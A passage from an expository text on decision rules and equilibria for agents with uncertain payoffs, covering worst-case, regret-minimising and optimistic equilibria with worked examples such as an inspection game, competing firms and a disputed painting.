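The proof is close to Nash's. For any one goal assignment, an agent's expected payoff is a linear function of the probabilities it gives to its own actions. Its guaranteed payoff is the minimum of these functions, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. A mixture of two strategies therefore guarantees at least the same weighted average of their separate guarantees.

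If the possible payoffs are bounded, the guaranteed payoff also varies continuously with everyone's probabilities. Each agent's set of best responses is then non-empty and convex, and a limit of best responses is itself a best response. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore implies that some profile is a best response to itself. If agents have private information and finitely many possible goals, the same argument applies to the list of action probabilities that each rule specifies for each goal.

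Every ex post equilibrium is also a worst-case equilibrium. In an ex post equilibrium, σᵢ(uᵢ) gives agent i at least as much as any alternative x for each combination of the others' goals, so the lowest payoff from σᵢ(uᵢ) is at least as high as the lowest payoff from x. The converse is false, because the large format game has a worst-case equilibrium that is not an ex post equilibrium.

### The worst-case solution of the format game

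These rules form a worst-case equilibrium for the large candidate set:

| Agent and goal | Probability of X | Guaranteed payoff | Least favourable partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, MATCH | 1/2 | 2/3 | DIFFER |
| Agent 1, PREFER-X | 1 | 4/3 | DIFFER |
| Agent 2, MATCH | 1 | 1 | MATCH |
| Agent 2, PREFER-X | 1 | 3/2 | MATCH |
| Agent 2, DIFFER | 1/3 | 1/2 | MATCH |

PREFER-X agents choose X because it always gives them more than Y. If agent 2 is a MATCH agent, it faces a partner that chooses X with probability 1/2 or 1. Both probabilities are above 1/3, so X is its best response in either case.

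Suppose a MATCH agent 1 chooses X with probability x. If agent 2 is MATCH or PREFER-X, agent 2 chooses X and agent 1 gets 2x. If agent 2 is DIFFER, it chooses X with probability 1/3, so agent 1 gets 2/3 whatever x is. Agent 1's guaranteed payoff is the smaller of 2x and 2/3. This reaches its maximum of 2/3 when x is at least 1/3, so x = 1/2 is a best response.

If a DIFFER agent chooses X with probability x, it gets 1/2 against a MATCH agent 1, which is equally likely to choose either format. Against a PREFER-X agent 1, it gets 1 − x. The smaller of 1/2 and 1 − x is highest when x is at most 1/2, so x = 1/3 is a best response.

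In the only other worst-case equilibrium, MATCH agents choose X with probability 1/3, DIFFER agents choose it with probability 1/2, and PREFER-X agents still always choose it. Each agent is then using a *security strategy*, which maximises the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. A MATCH agent 2 is guaranteed only 2/3 instead of 1, a PREFER-X agent 2 only 4/3 instead of 3/2, and no agent is guaranteed more than in the first equilibrium. Planning for the worst case therefore doesn't remove the problem of choosing among equilibria.

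The small set also has two worst-case equilibria. In one, both agents always choose X, which is an equilibrium by the result about ex post equilibria. In the other, MATCH agents choose X with probability 1/3. The rule that MATCH agents choose Y was an equilibrium of Harsanyi's lottery when PREFER-X was unlikely, but it is not a worst-case equilibrium because it guarantees a MATCH agent nothing.

### Inspecting an employee

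Aghassi and Bertsimas illustrated their model with a version of the inspection game. An employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. Working costs the employee g and inspecting costs the employer h. The employer pays a wage w unless an inspection catches the employee shirking. In the same game, Loizou uses w = 15, g = 9 and h = 5 when there is no uncertainty.

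With these numbers, working gives the employee 15 − 9 = 6. Shirking gives 15 if there is no inspection and 0 if there is one, so the employee is indifferent when the employer inspects with probability 3/5. An inspection costs the employer 5 and saves 15 if the employee is shirking, so the employer is indifferent when the employee shirks with probability 1/3. These probabilities form the only Nash equilibrium.

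Now suppose that g may be anything from 6 to 12 and h anything from 4 to 6, and that neither side knows the exact costs. The employee's lowest payoff always comes at g = 12 and the employer's at h = 6, so they act as if these were the true costs. The employer now inspects with probability 12/15 = 4/5, and the employee shirks with probability 6/15 = 2/5. Uncertainty about the cost of working changes how often the employer inspects because an inspection probability of 3/5 can no longer be part of an equilibrium. At that probability the employee would always shirk, and the employer would then always inspect.

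The least favourable costs are obvious in this game, but they are harder to find when there are many unknown payoffs with constraints connecting them. Suppose the set is polyhedral, which means that finitely many linear inequalities describe it. Let α be the list of unknown payoffs, and let Fα ≥ d be the inequalities. With the others' strategies fixed, agent i's expected payoff is α·y(x), where y(x) contains the probabilities with which its strategy x leads to each payoff. Linear programming duality then gives

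min { α·y(x) : Fα ≥ d } = max { d·η : Fᵀη = y(x), η ≥ 0 }.

The agent's problem was to maximise a minimum. Replacing the minimum with the right-hand side turns this into a single maximisation over x and the auxiliary variables η, which a computer can solve as a linear programme.

One finds an equilibrium by writing down the conditions under which every agent's solution is optimal and solving them together. These conditions form a system of equations and inequalities in which different agents' probabilities are multiplied together. Dropping the auxiliary variables from the system's solutions leaves the equilibria. Nash equilibria solve the same general kind of system, so Aghassi describes the two computations as analogous. Loizou also implements several methods that find equilibria approximately.

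### The price of caution

The worst-case rule often leaves an agent with many strategies to choose from. In the format game, a MATCH agent 1 can guarantee itself 2/3 by choosing X with any probability from 1/3 to 1. The equilibrium requires a probability of 1/2. Yet choosing X every time would raise its payoff from 1 to 2 if agent 2 is MATCH or PREFER-X, and would leave it at 2/3 if agent 2 is DIFFER.

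Agents in an ordinary mixed equilibrium are also indifferent between their options, but unlike agent 1 here, they don't give up a possible gain by keeping their strategy. If agent 1 took the gain by always choosing X, a DIFFER agent would respond by always choosing Y, and agent 1's guaranteed payoff would fall to 0. In the other worst-case equilibrium, a MATCH agent 1 would also lose nothing and might gain by choosing X more often. The large set therefore has no worst-case equilibrium if agents break ties in favour of strategies that are never worse and sometimes better. The existence theorem holds only because agents compare strategies solely by their lowest payoff.

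A very unlikely candidate can determine what the agents do. Suppose agent 2 is DIFFER one time in twenty. In the equilibrium in the table, a MATCH agent 1 averages about 0.98. If it always chose X, it would average at least 1.9, even if DIFFER agents always answered with Y. Without DIFFER in the set, both agents could always choose X, and a MATCH agent 1 would always get 2. Similarly, the result in the inspection game depends only on the endpoints 12 and 6, and endpoints are usually what people who estimate ranges know least about. The result is the same whether costs near those endpoints are common or extremely rare.

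Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, acknowledge that this attitude may seem paranoid, because the agent acts as if nature chose the payoffs to hurt it. They therefore give each agent a level of uncertainty δ between 0 and 1. The agent considers the set δU + (1 − δ)α⁰, where α⁰ is its best guess about the unknown parameters. Lowering δ shrinks this set from the whole of U at δ = 1 to α⁰ alone at δ = 0. In the inspection game, with a best guess of 9 for g, δ = 1/2 would reduce the range from 6–12 to 7.5–10.5. The agent is then less cautious, but its choice still depends on the endpoint of the smaller range. The adjustment also requires numerical parameters, so it doesn't directly apply to a list containing MATCH, PREFER-X and DIFFER.

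Two agents may also plan for situations that can't both be real. Suppose agent 2 will have to pay agent 1 some amount between 1 and 3. Agent 1 plans for 1 and agent 2 plans for 3. The payoffs they count on are therefore 1 and −3, which add up to −2, while in every possible game the payoffs add up to 0. An agent can prepare for a bad case without believing it will happen, so this isn't inconsistent. But an analyst who took the guaranteed payoffs as a forecast would be wrong about at least one of the agents, and usually about both.

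### Planning for the worst probabilities

An agent may not know exactly how likely DIFFER is but still be sure that it is rare. Loizou developed *distributionally robust games* for this kind of partial knowledge. The agents share a set of probability distributions over the unknown payoffs, and each maximises its expected payoff under the least favourable distribution in the set. The agents have no private information.

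Agents in Loizou's model can also be averse to risk. They evaluate each strategy by its *conditional value at risk*, which is roughly the average result over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the total probability. When the share is 1, this is the ordinary average and the agent is risk-neutral.

For risk-neutral agents, the earlier models are special cases that correspond to particular choices of the set. If the set contains only one distribution, the result is a Bayesian game without private information. If it contains all distributions over the possible payoffs, the result is the model of Aghassi and Bertsimas, because the least favourable distribution then puts all its weight on the worst case. If only one payoff table is possible, the result is an ordinary game.

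The same idea applies to the large format game, where the agents know their own goals. Suppose they agree only that agent 2 is DIFFER with probability at most 0.05. Consider the rules under which DIFFER agents choose Y and all others choose X. Under the least favourable distribution, a MATCH agent 1 meets X with probability 0.95, so its expected payoff is 1.9 from choosing X and 0.05 from choosing Y. Agent 2 always faces X, so its best response is Y if it is DIFFER and X if it is MATCH or PREFER-X. These rules are therefore an equilibrium.

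The bound of 5% raises a MATCH agent 1's guarantee from 2/3 to 1.9. With a general bound b, the guarantee is 2(1 − b), and the same rules remain an equilibrium until b reaches 2/3, where the guarantee is 2/3, the same as without a bound. For any b below 2/3, a MATCH agent 1 does strictly worse by moving away from X, so the problem with ties disappears. Even a very rough upper limit on the probability of an awkward goal is therefore much more useful than a bare list of goals.

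The guarantee now applies only to an average. A MATCH agent 1 that meets a DIFFER agent gets 0 instead of the 2/3 it would get in the table's equilibrium. An agent that interacts many times can accept this more easily than one that interacts once.

### Approximate equilibria, and what uncertainty costs

An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Crespi and colleagues prove that every worst-case equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the *nominal* game, in which the unknown parameters have their best-guess values. Their ε measures the *opportunity cost of uncertainty*, the extra payoff an agent could get by being less uncertain while the others' actions stay the same.

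A simple version of the argument shows why this is so. Let f(x) be an agent's nominal payoff from x, with the others' actions fixed, and let ρ(x) be its guaranteed payoff. Since the best guess is in the set, ρ(x) is never above f(x). Suppose that it is never lower by more than ε. If the agent's equilibrium strategy is x and some alternative is x′, then

f(x′) ≤ ρ(x′) + ε ≤ ρ(x) + ε ≤ f(x) + ε,

where the middle step holds because x maximises ρ. Switching to x′ therefore gains at most ε.

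In the inspection game, suppose the true costs are the nominal 9 and 5. The employer inspects with probability 4/5, so working gives the employee 6 and shirking gives 3. The employee shirks with probability 2/5 and so averages 4.8, which is 1.2 less than always working would give. Each inspection costs the employer 5 and saves it 6 on average, a net gain of 1. The employer forgoes this gain a fifth of the time, so it loses 0.2 on average. Neither player could gain more than 1.2 by changing strategy alone, so the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the nominal game for ε = 1.2.

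Conversely, Crespi and colleagues show that adding suitable uncertainty can turn any ε-Nash equilibrium of a nominal game into a worst-case equilibrium. For pure profiles, one way is to suppose that every alternative to an agent's current action might yield up to ε less than expected. A cautious agent then has no reason to switch. This gives agents a motive for passing up small gains, which is otherwise hard to explain. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who can choose the uncertainty after seeing the behaviour can account for every ε-Nash equilibrium. Crespi and colleagues observe that a particular uncertainty set usually fits only some of these equilibria, so the theory makes stronger predictions if there is independent evidence about the set.

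As uncertainty vanishes, worst-case equilibria converge smoothly to Nash equilibria of the nominal game, under some regularity conditions on the payoffs. Larger amounts of uncertainty can produce very different equilibria. *Robust games* (Radi, 2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, extended the model of Aghassi and Bertsimas to a broader class of payoffs and included a model of two competing producers that behaved quite differently with and without uncertainty. In an example from the later paper, two identical producers have a single equilibrium, with equal outputs, when they know their payoffs. Adding a simple uncertainty set creates several equilibria, including some in which one firm produces more than the other.

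Uncertainty can also make both agents richer. In the earlier example, two firms faced a price of 2 minus their total output and a unit cost of 1. When they cared only about profit, each produced 1/3 and earned 1/9. Now suppose the price might be up to 1/4 lower than this formula gives. Each firm plans for the lowest possible price and produces 1/4. If the price turns out to follow the formula, each earns 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is as much as they could have earned by forming a cartel and splitting the profit equally.

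Either firm could earn 9/64 by raising its output to 3/8 while the other stayed at 1/4. Its opportunity cost of uncertainty is therefore 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64. Each firm would like to resolve its own uncertainty, but both earn more when both are uncertain than when neither is. Their customers are worse off, because total output falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the price rises from 4/3 to 3/2.

### Games that move between states

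A Markov game moves through a series of states. In each state the agents act and receive payoffs, and the state and actions determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *robust Markov game*, the agents know only a set that contains these probabilities. Agent i's guaranteed value in state s, with the others' strategies fixed, satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = max over x of min over P of E[ payoff now + Vᵢ(next state) ],

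where P ranges over the possible transition probabilities. If the game has a last step, one can compute the values backwards from there. In an equilibrium, every agent's strategy achieves this maximum.

Researchers have mainly used these games to study agents that train in a simulator and then operate in a somewhat different world. Estimating the transition probabilities from simulated play can take far more data as the number of agents grows, because the next state may depend on the combination of all the agents' actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 20 individual actions but 1,024 joint actions.

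The agents in these games are uncertain about how the world responds to actions, not about what other agents want. If a partner's unknown goal is treated as part of the unknown dynamics, the worst-case goal can change at every step, because the equation for Vᵢ takes a new minimum each time. Goals usually change less often.

The difference can be large. Suppose a MATCH agent plays 100 rounds with a partner that always uses the same format, but the agent doesn't know which. It can choose X in the first round and copy its partner from then on, which guarantees a total of at least 99. If it has to plan for a partner that might change format in any round, it can guarantee only an average of 2/3 per round, or about 67 in total. The guarantee is lower because an agent that treats a fixed goal as changeable dynamics can't use its partner's past behaviour to predict what the partner will do next.

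### Guarding against what others do

A worst-case equilibrium protects agents against each other's unknown goals only if everyone follows the equilibrium rules. In the format game, a DIFFER agent can guarantee itself 1/2 either by always choosing Y or by choosing Y with probability 2/3. If the DIFFER agent always chooses Y, a MATCH agent 1 that tosses a fair coin gets 1/2 instead of the 2/3 it was counting on.

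Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, start from this uncertainty about behaviour. It can have many causes, including unknown goals, mistakes and limited computing power, and they think it is often too difficult to model each of them. In a *strategically robust equilibrium*, each agent knows its own payoffs and maximises

min over σ in B(s₋ᵢ, ε) of uᵢ(x, σ),

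where B(s₋ᵢ, ε) contains every distribution of the others' actions within distance ε of what they do in equilibrium. At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium. If ε is large enough to include every distribution, each agent uses a security strategy. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the two coincide, so ε makes no difference.

The distance comes from optimal transport theory. It is the smallest weighted total of probability that must be moved between actions to turn one distribution into the other. Some moves can have more weight than others, so a modeler can specify that stopping is closer to slowing down than to driving on. Unlike some other measures, the distance also allows for actions that the other agents never take in equilibrium.

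In the main example, a father and daughter want to cross a road as an autonomous vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one pure Nash equilibrium, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses instead, the payoffs drop to −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The other, in which the vehicle stops and the family crosses, is dangerous if the vehicle's sensors fail. If both use security strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. For intermediate values of ε, the vehicle decelerates and the family waits in a strategically robust equilibrium. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the vehicle would do better to maintain its speed if the family were certain to wait.

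In the format game, we can measure the distance between two strategies by the difference in their probabilities of choosing X. Suppose that both agents are MATCH and know it. At (Y, Y), each agent guards against a partner that chooses X with probability up to ε. It stays with Y if ε is at most 1/3 and otherwise prefers its security strategy. At (X, X), an agent stays with X if ε is at most 2/3. So when ε is between 1/3 and 2/3, only the better pure equilibrium, (X, X), remains. If ε exceeds 2/3, both agents choose X with probability 1/3 and get an expected payoff of 2/3, although each would get 2 if both chose X.

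Even so, a small ε gives little protection against being wrong about another agent's goal. If agent 1 expects a MATCH partner that always chooses X and meets a DIFFER agent that always chooses Y, the distance between the two strategies is 1. To allow for this, agent 1 would have to set ε so high that it used its security strategy against everyone. The set B is also defined around equilibrium behaviour, and computing that behaviour requires a payoff function for every agent.

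Strategically robust equilibria exist under the same assumptions as mixed Nash equilibria. Lanzetti and colleagues also prove that finding one in a finite game belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class, even with two players. The proof uses duality to replace the minimum with an imaginary opponent that can change the other agents' actions but is penalized for each change. The resulting game has ordinary Nash equilibria, so existing methods can search for them.

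Lanzetti and colleagues report that robustness often raised every agent's payoff in their experiments on small two-player games, congestion games and competing producers. They call this effect coordination via robustification. The two firms described earlier show how it can arise. Suppose each firm knows the price formula but guards against the other producing up to ε more than in equilibrium. Each then produces (1 − ε)/3. With ε = 1/4, they again produce 1/4 each and earn 1/8. Both firms earn more than in the Nash equilibrium if ε is between 0 and 1/2, but less if they are more cautious than that.

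*Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to large populations in which each agent's cost depends only on its own action and on an aggregate, such as total demand for electricity. Each agent guards against errors in the aggregate and treats its own effect on it as negligible, so the computation needed to find an equilibrium does not depend on the number of agents. In an experiment on charging electric vehicles, robustness lowered every agent's equilibrium cost. In some settings, a well-chosen ε brought the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the total cost in equilibrium to the lowest possible total, down to 1, so drivers who guarded only against their own losses did as well together as they would have under a central planner.

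*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) studies agents that steer a shared system over time. In its first example, two controllers try to bring a number to zero. Without control, the number grows by 5% per step. Under the Nash equilibrium, it shrinks by about 2% per step, so about 36% of the original value remains after 50 steps. But if one controller acts slightly too weakly, the number can instead grow by 1% per step and reach 164% of its original value over the same period.

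In Velasevic and colleagues' model, each agent plans against an imaginary adversary that controls the other agents' inputs and is penalized for departing from their actual policies. A very high penalty gives the Nash equilibrium. Lowering it makes the agent more cautious, and in the limit the agent treats the others as arbitrary disturbances, as in robust control. If the agents are cautious enough, the equilibrium is also unique and easier to compute. In simulations of vehicle platoons, inventory management and network control, robust policies held up better when other agents departed from their expected policies. In some cases they also improved individual performance or total welfare when every agent followed its expected policy.

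## Equilibrium among agents that plan for the best case or for least regret

An optimist reverses the worst-case rule and chooses the strategy with the highest payoff it could possibly get. Rules σᵢ from goals to strategies form a *best-case equilibrium* if, for every agent i and every goal uᵢ it might have, σᵢ(uᵢ) is a strategy x that maximises

max over u₋ᵢ compatible with uᵢ of uᵢ(x, σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)).

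This describes the agents' attitude, whereas a possible equilibrium is a property of a profile. (Y, Y) is a possible equilibrium of the large format game, but an optimist in that game chooses Y only if its goal is DIFFER.

The large game has exactly one best-case equilibrium. PREFER-X agents always choose X. Either agent might be PREFER-X, so a MATCH agent in either position can hope that its partner will choose X. Choosing X would then give it 2, its highest possible payoff, so MATCH agents also choose X. A DIFFER agent is certain to face X, so it chooses Y.

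Other games have no best-case equilibrium, even if the agents randomise. Suppose agent 1 is DIFFER, and agent 2 is either MATCH or its mirror image, which gets 2 when both choose Y and 1 when both choose X. Let x be the probability that agent 1 chooses X. If x is below 1/3, agent 2 chooses Y whichever goal it has, so agent 1 should always choose X. If x is above 2/3, agent 2 always chooses X, so agent 1 should always choose Y. If x is between 1/3 and 2/3, a MATCH agent chooses X and its mirror image chooses Y. Agent 1's best-case payoff is then 1 from either pure choice, but less from any mixture. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, one kind of partner may randomise, but agent 1 can still get a best-case payoff of 1 from a pure choice and not from its mixture, so no value of x is a best response to the behaviour it causes.

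The worst-case proof fails for agents that plan for the best case because the highest of several linear functions is convex, not concave. Mixing two equally good strategies can therefore be worse than using either one.

Between the two extremes is a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for a single decision maker. It scores each strategy as

π × (its highest payoff) + (1 − π) × (its lowest payoff),

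where π is a degree of optimism between 0 and 1. Suppose that DIFFER agents choose Y and all others choose X. If a MATCH agent 1 chooses X with a probability x of at least 1/3, it gets 2x from most partners and 1 − x from DIFFER, so its score is 2πx + (1 − π)(1 − x). This rises with x whenever π exceeds 1/3. Fairly mild optimism is therefore enough to keep the best-case rules in equilibrium.

### Choosing to be an optimist

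*Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Lee and Walrand, 2009) lets the players choose π. Each of two players picks a number, such as a quantity to produce, and knows only the range of the other's private parameter. Player i applies Hurwicz's rule to the set of actions that player j might take. Player i's choice also depends on its own parameter, so its possible choices form a set too. The two sets are an *uncertainty equilibrium* if each results from applying the rule to the other.

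Such an equilibrium exists if each player's best choice is unique and varies continuously with that player's parameter and attitude and with the other player's set. The format game doesn't meet this condition, because a player's best choice can jump from X to Y. If both ranges shrink to single points, the result is a Nash equilibrium whatever the players' attitudes.

In their main example, two firms sell the same good at a price of 1 minus their total output. Suppose that unit costs can be anything from 0 to 0.3, and are in fact 0.1 for both firms. An optimistic firm expects its rival to produce little, and so produces more itself:

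| Attitudes | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both pessimistic | 0.283 each | 0.094 each |
| One optimistic, one pessimistic | 0.383 and 0.233 | 0.109 and 0.066 |
| Both optimistic | 0.333 each | 0.078 each |

A firm earns more as an optimist whatever the other firm does, yet both firms earn less when both are optimists than when both are pessimists. Lee and Walrand prove that this prisoner's dilemma arises whenever the firms face the same range of costs and no cost exceeds 1/3. Worst-case planning can raise competing firms' profits by restraining their output, but here the restraint doesn't last if the firms can choose their attitudes. Even a firm that compares attitudes by the lowest profit each could bring should be fully optimistic if costs never exceed 1/4.

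The optimist gains because its rival knows about the optimism and cuts output from 0.283 to 0.233. If a firm became an optimist in secret, its rival would stay at 0.283, and the firm would produce 0.358 and earn 0.093, slightly less than before. So the example shows that a firm can gain from being known as an optimist, which is a kind of commitment, but not that optimism is a good way to decide.

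Lee and Walrand's conclusion is less secure in their other example, where each of two players gains by consuming a resource and loses as total consumption damages the environment. Player i's payoff is xᵢ − exp(x₁ + x₂ − θᵢ). They conclude that optimism is again dominant, but their calculation lets a pessimist consume a negative amount. If consumption can't go below zero, θ can range from 0.1 to 0.9, and both players have θ = 0.9, a pessimist facing an optimist gets −1. A second optimist in the pessimist's place would get less, about −1.38 in the symmetric equilibrium.

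### Optimism without numbers

Hurwicz's rule needs payoffs that one can average, but *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) defines optimistic and pessimistic equilibria for agents that can only rank outcomes. Each agent ranks the situations it can't rule out both by plausibility and by desirability, and considers only the most plausible situations when it compares actions. An optimist prefers the action with the more desirable best outcome, and a pessimist prefers the action with the more desirable worst outcome. A joint action is an equilibrium if each agent's action is at least as good as its alternatives by this standard, with the others' actions held fixed.

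Lorini proves that agents reach such an equilibrium if they all share one of these attitudes, choose rationally by its standard and hold correct beliefs about what the others will do. The result depends heavily on the correct beliefs, as do similar results about Nash equilibrium.

In his example, two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each wants to avoid both a collision and a delay. For optimists and pessimists alike, it is a best response to continue if the other vehicle stops and to stop if it continues, because the two actions determine the outcome. The same is true in the format game if agents know their own goals. Attitude matters only if something is still uncertain once everyone's actions are fixed. In Le Roux's example, where going left yields a payoff of 0 or 5 and going right yields 1, 2 or 3, an optimist goes left and a pessimist goes right.

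### Angels and daemons

Another way to balance optimism and pessimism is to model them as opposing players in a game. In *Uncertainty Analysis of Simple Macroeconomic Models Using Angel-Daemon Games*, Gabarro and Serna (2016) start with an analyst who specifies which parameters of a model might change, how far each could move, and how many could move at once. An imaginary *angel* then picks which favourable changes happen, and a *daemon* picks the unfavourable ones. The Nash equilibrium of their game serves as an estimate of the uncertainty. The analysis is purely pessimistic if only the daemon may act and purely optimistic if only the angel may.

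In one of their models of an economy, national income is 1,100. The angel can raise the share of extra income that people spend from 0.75 to 0.8, or raise government spending by 50. The daemon can raise taxes by 50, cut government spending by 25, or raise the price level from 2 to 3. Suppose each makes one change, the angel to raise national income and the daemon to lower it. Raising prices is the daemon's best move whatever the angel does, and the angel's best reply is to raise the share that people spend. Income is then about 1,119. The daemon alone would have lowered it to 1,017, and the angel alone would have raised it to 1,211.

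One could apply the method to unknown goals by letting the angel and the daemon pick them. It would then estimate how well a given arrangement performs, but not what the agents should choose. The method also replaces Hurwicz's π with the number of changes each side may make, which someone still has to set.

### Planning for least regret

An agent can also compare what it gets with what it could have got. Suppose it follows strategy x, and the others have goals u₋ᵢ and follow their rules. Its *regret* is

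max over y of uᵢ(y, σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(x, σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)),

the amount it loses by not having known the others' goals. In a *minimax-regret equilibrium*, each agent's strategy minimises its largest regret over all the goals the others might have. The definition comes from Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, a paper first presented in 2004. They wanted a concept that needs no probabilities but is less demanding than ex post equilibrium.

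They prove that every game with finitely many agents, actions and goals has a minimax-regret equilibrium if agents may randomise. For any one combination of the others' goals, an agent's regret is a fixed number minus a linear function of its own probabilities. The largest regret over all combinations is therefore a convex function of those probabilities, so the strategies that minimise it form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem applies as it did for worst-case equilibria. Without randomisation, there may be no equilibrium.

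Ex post equilibria are exactly the rules under which no agent can have any regret, so any ex post equilibrium is also a minimax-regret equilibrium. If no ex post equilibrium exists, the largest regret measures how far the agents are from one.

In the small format game, the only minimax-regret equilibrium is the ex post one, in which both agents always choose X. In the large game, suppose again that DIFFER agents choose Y and all others choose X, except that a MATCH agent 1 chooses X with probability x. Against a partner that chooses X, agent 1 gets 2x and could have had 2, so its regret is 2 − 2x. Against a DIFFER agent, it gets 1 − x and could have had 1, so its regret is x. Its maximum regret is lowest when the two are equal, at x = 2/3. The other agents have no regret, because Y is the best choice for a DIFFER agent whether it faces X with probability 2/3 or 1, and X is the best choice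 for a MATCH agent 2. This is the only minimax-regret equilibrium of the large game.

### The three solutions compared

The table shows what happens to a MATCH agent 1 in the large game under each rule. The worst-case row uses the equilibrium in which this agent tosses a fair coin.

| Agents plan for | MATCH chooses X with probability | DIFFER chooses X with probability | MATCH's payoff against an X-player | MATCH's payoff against DIFFER |
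|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Least regret | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Best case | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that assigns probabilities to the other agent's goals could compare average payoffs. Let d be the probability that agent 2 is DIFFER. If DIFFER agents choose Y and all others choose X, a MATCH agent 1 should choose X when d is below 2/3. The same limit applies to a cautious agent that knows only an upper bound on d. The optimist also chooses X, which is the right choice for an agent with probabilities unless DIFFER is more than twice as likely as all the other goals together.

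The averages over whole solutions are different, because the DIFFER agent's behaviour also changes between solutions. A MATCH agent 1 averages 2 − 2d in the best-case solution, 4/3 − d in the least-regret solution and 1 − d/3 in the worst-case solution. The best-case solution gives the highest average when d is below 3/5, and the worst-case solution does when d is above 3/5. The least-regret solution never gives the highest average. Worst-case planning does well at high values of d partly because the DIFFER agent is also cautious and chooses X a third of the time.

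### A designer that minimises regret

The designer of a game's rules may be as uncertain about the agents' goals as the agents are about each other's. Hyafil and Boutilier propose that the designer also minimise regret, which is the gap between what the chosen rules achieve and what the best alternative rules would have achieved for the same goals. This is especially useful when agents reveal their goals only in part. For example, a bidder might say only that a painting is worth between 50 and 100 to her, because working out an exact value is too much trouble. The designer then has to choose an outcome without knowing which is best.

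They tested the approach on cases in which agents report their goals in full. In one of them, a divorcing couple own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either of them, hang it in a museum or burn it. A person with low attachment to the painting gets 2 from having it, 1 if it goes to the museum and 0 if the other person has it. With high attachment, these numbers are 100, 50 and 0. Burning it costs either kind of person 10. The arbitrator wants the highest total payoff, but no money can change hands, and each person must be willing to report truthfully. These are the rules with the least regret:

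| Reported attachment | Husband gets it | Wife gets it | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Husband low, wife high | 0.227 | 0.727 | 0.045 |
| Husband high, wife low | 0.727 | 0.227 | 0.045 |
| Both high | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 |

The small chance of burning the painting deters people from lying about their attachment. If the wife's attachment is low and her husband reports low attachment, exaggerating hers raises her chance of getting the painting from 0.5 to 0.727. This is worth about 0.45 to her, but the added risk of a fire cancels that gain. Someone with high attachment cares much more about getting the painting than about the fire. The arbitrator's largest regret, 27.7, arises when only one person has high attachment. Giving that person the painting would produce a total of 100, while these rules produce about 72.

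If the couple can make payments, the arbitrator can avoid all regret by giving the painting to whoever values it more and charging a recipient with high attachment just enough to remove the incentive to lie. An arbitrator who wants revenue instead has a regret of 44.5, or 15.2 if the arbitrator may sometimes pay the couple.

### Priors that come out of the solution

Harsanyi's players need a prior before they can choose, whereas *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) makes the prior part of the solution. All the players face the same unknown parameter, and none has private information about it. In an *extended equilibrium*, each player has a strategy that maximises its expected payoff under its own subjective prior, and that prior maximises the player's expected regret, given everyone's strategies. Konczer adapts Nash's 1951 argument to prove that every finite game of this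 kind has an extended equilibrium.

In the main example, an attacking general can take a mountain route or a valley route, and a defending general must guard one of them. In calm weather, the defender wins if both choose the same route. A storm destroys any army that attacks through the mountains. The probability of a storm is unknown. In the only extended equilibrium, the attacker takes the mountain route with probability 0.586, and the defender guards it with probability 0.293. Guarding the mountains then wins with probability 0.586 in any weather. Guarding the valley wins with probability 0.414 in calm weather and for certain in a storm. The defender's prior gives calm weather a probability of 0.707, at which the two options are equally good for the defender. The attacker's prior gives calm weather a probability of only 0.414.

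Each general's prior thus gives more weight to the weather that suits him less. By their own priors, their chances of winning are 0.586 and 0.293, which add up to 0.879, although one of them is sure to win. No common prior leads to the same behaviour, because with a common prior the defender would guard the mountains as often as the attacker used the valley. Here he does so with probability 0.293, while the attacker uses the valley with probability 0.414.

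A player can't change how well it could have done with hindsight, so maximising expected payoff under a given prior is the same as minimising expected regret. The strategies in an extended equilibrium are therefore those that minimise each player's largest regret, and the concept adds the prior that would justify them. In the large format game, the two conditions give a MATCH agent 1 a prior of 2/3 for DIFFER, which is also where an agent with probabilities switches from X to Y. Agent 1 is indifferent between X and Y, and so willing to randomise, only at that value.

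This prior depends on what the agent stands to lose, so it is not an estimate. If a MATCH agent 1 got 4 instead of 2 when both chose X, its prior for DIFFER would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, even though it had learned nothing about its partner.

Konczer also proves a "No Fictional Faith" theorem, which states that a player can be certain of one value of the parameter only if the parameter doesn't affect which strategy is best for that player. Suppose a player's prior puts all its weight on calm weather. The player's strategy must then be best in calm weather, so the player's regret there is zero. Since the prior maximises expected regret, the player's regret must also be zero in a storm. The same strategy is therefore best in both kinds of weather, and any other prior would give the same expected regret.

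The theorem allows a player to give some values zero probability. One of Konczer's examples has two actions and three possible states. The first action gives a payoff of 1 in the first state, the second gives 1 in the third state, and both give 0 in the middle state. The player's prior is 1/2 for each outer state and 0 for the middle one, because a player can't regret its choice when both actions have the same payoff. Ignoring the middle state is harmless as long as the player faces only this choice. If a later choice depended on the middle state, the player would need a new prior.

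### What could justify each rule

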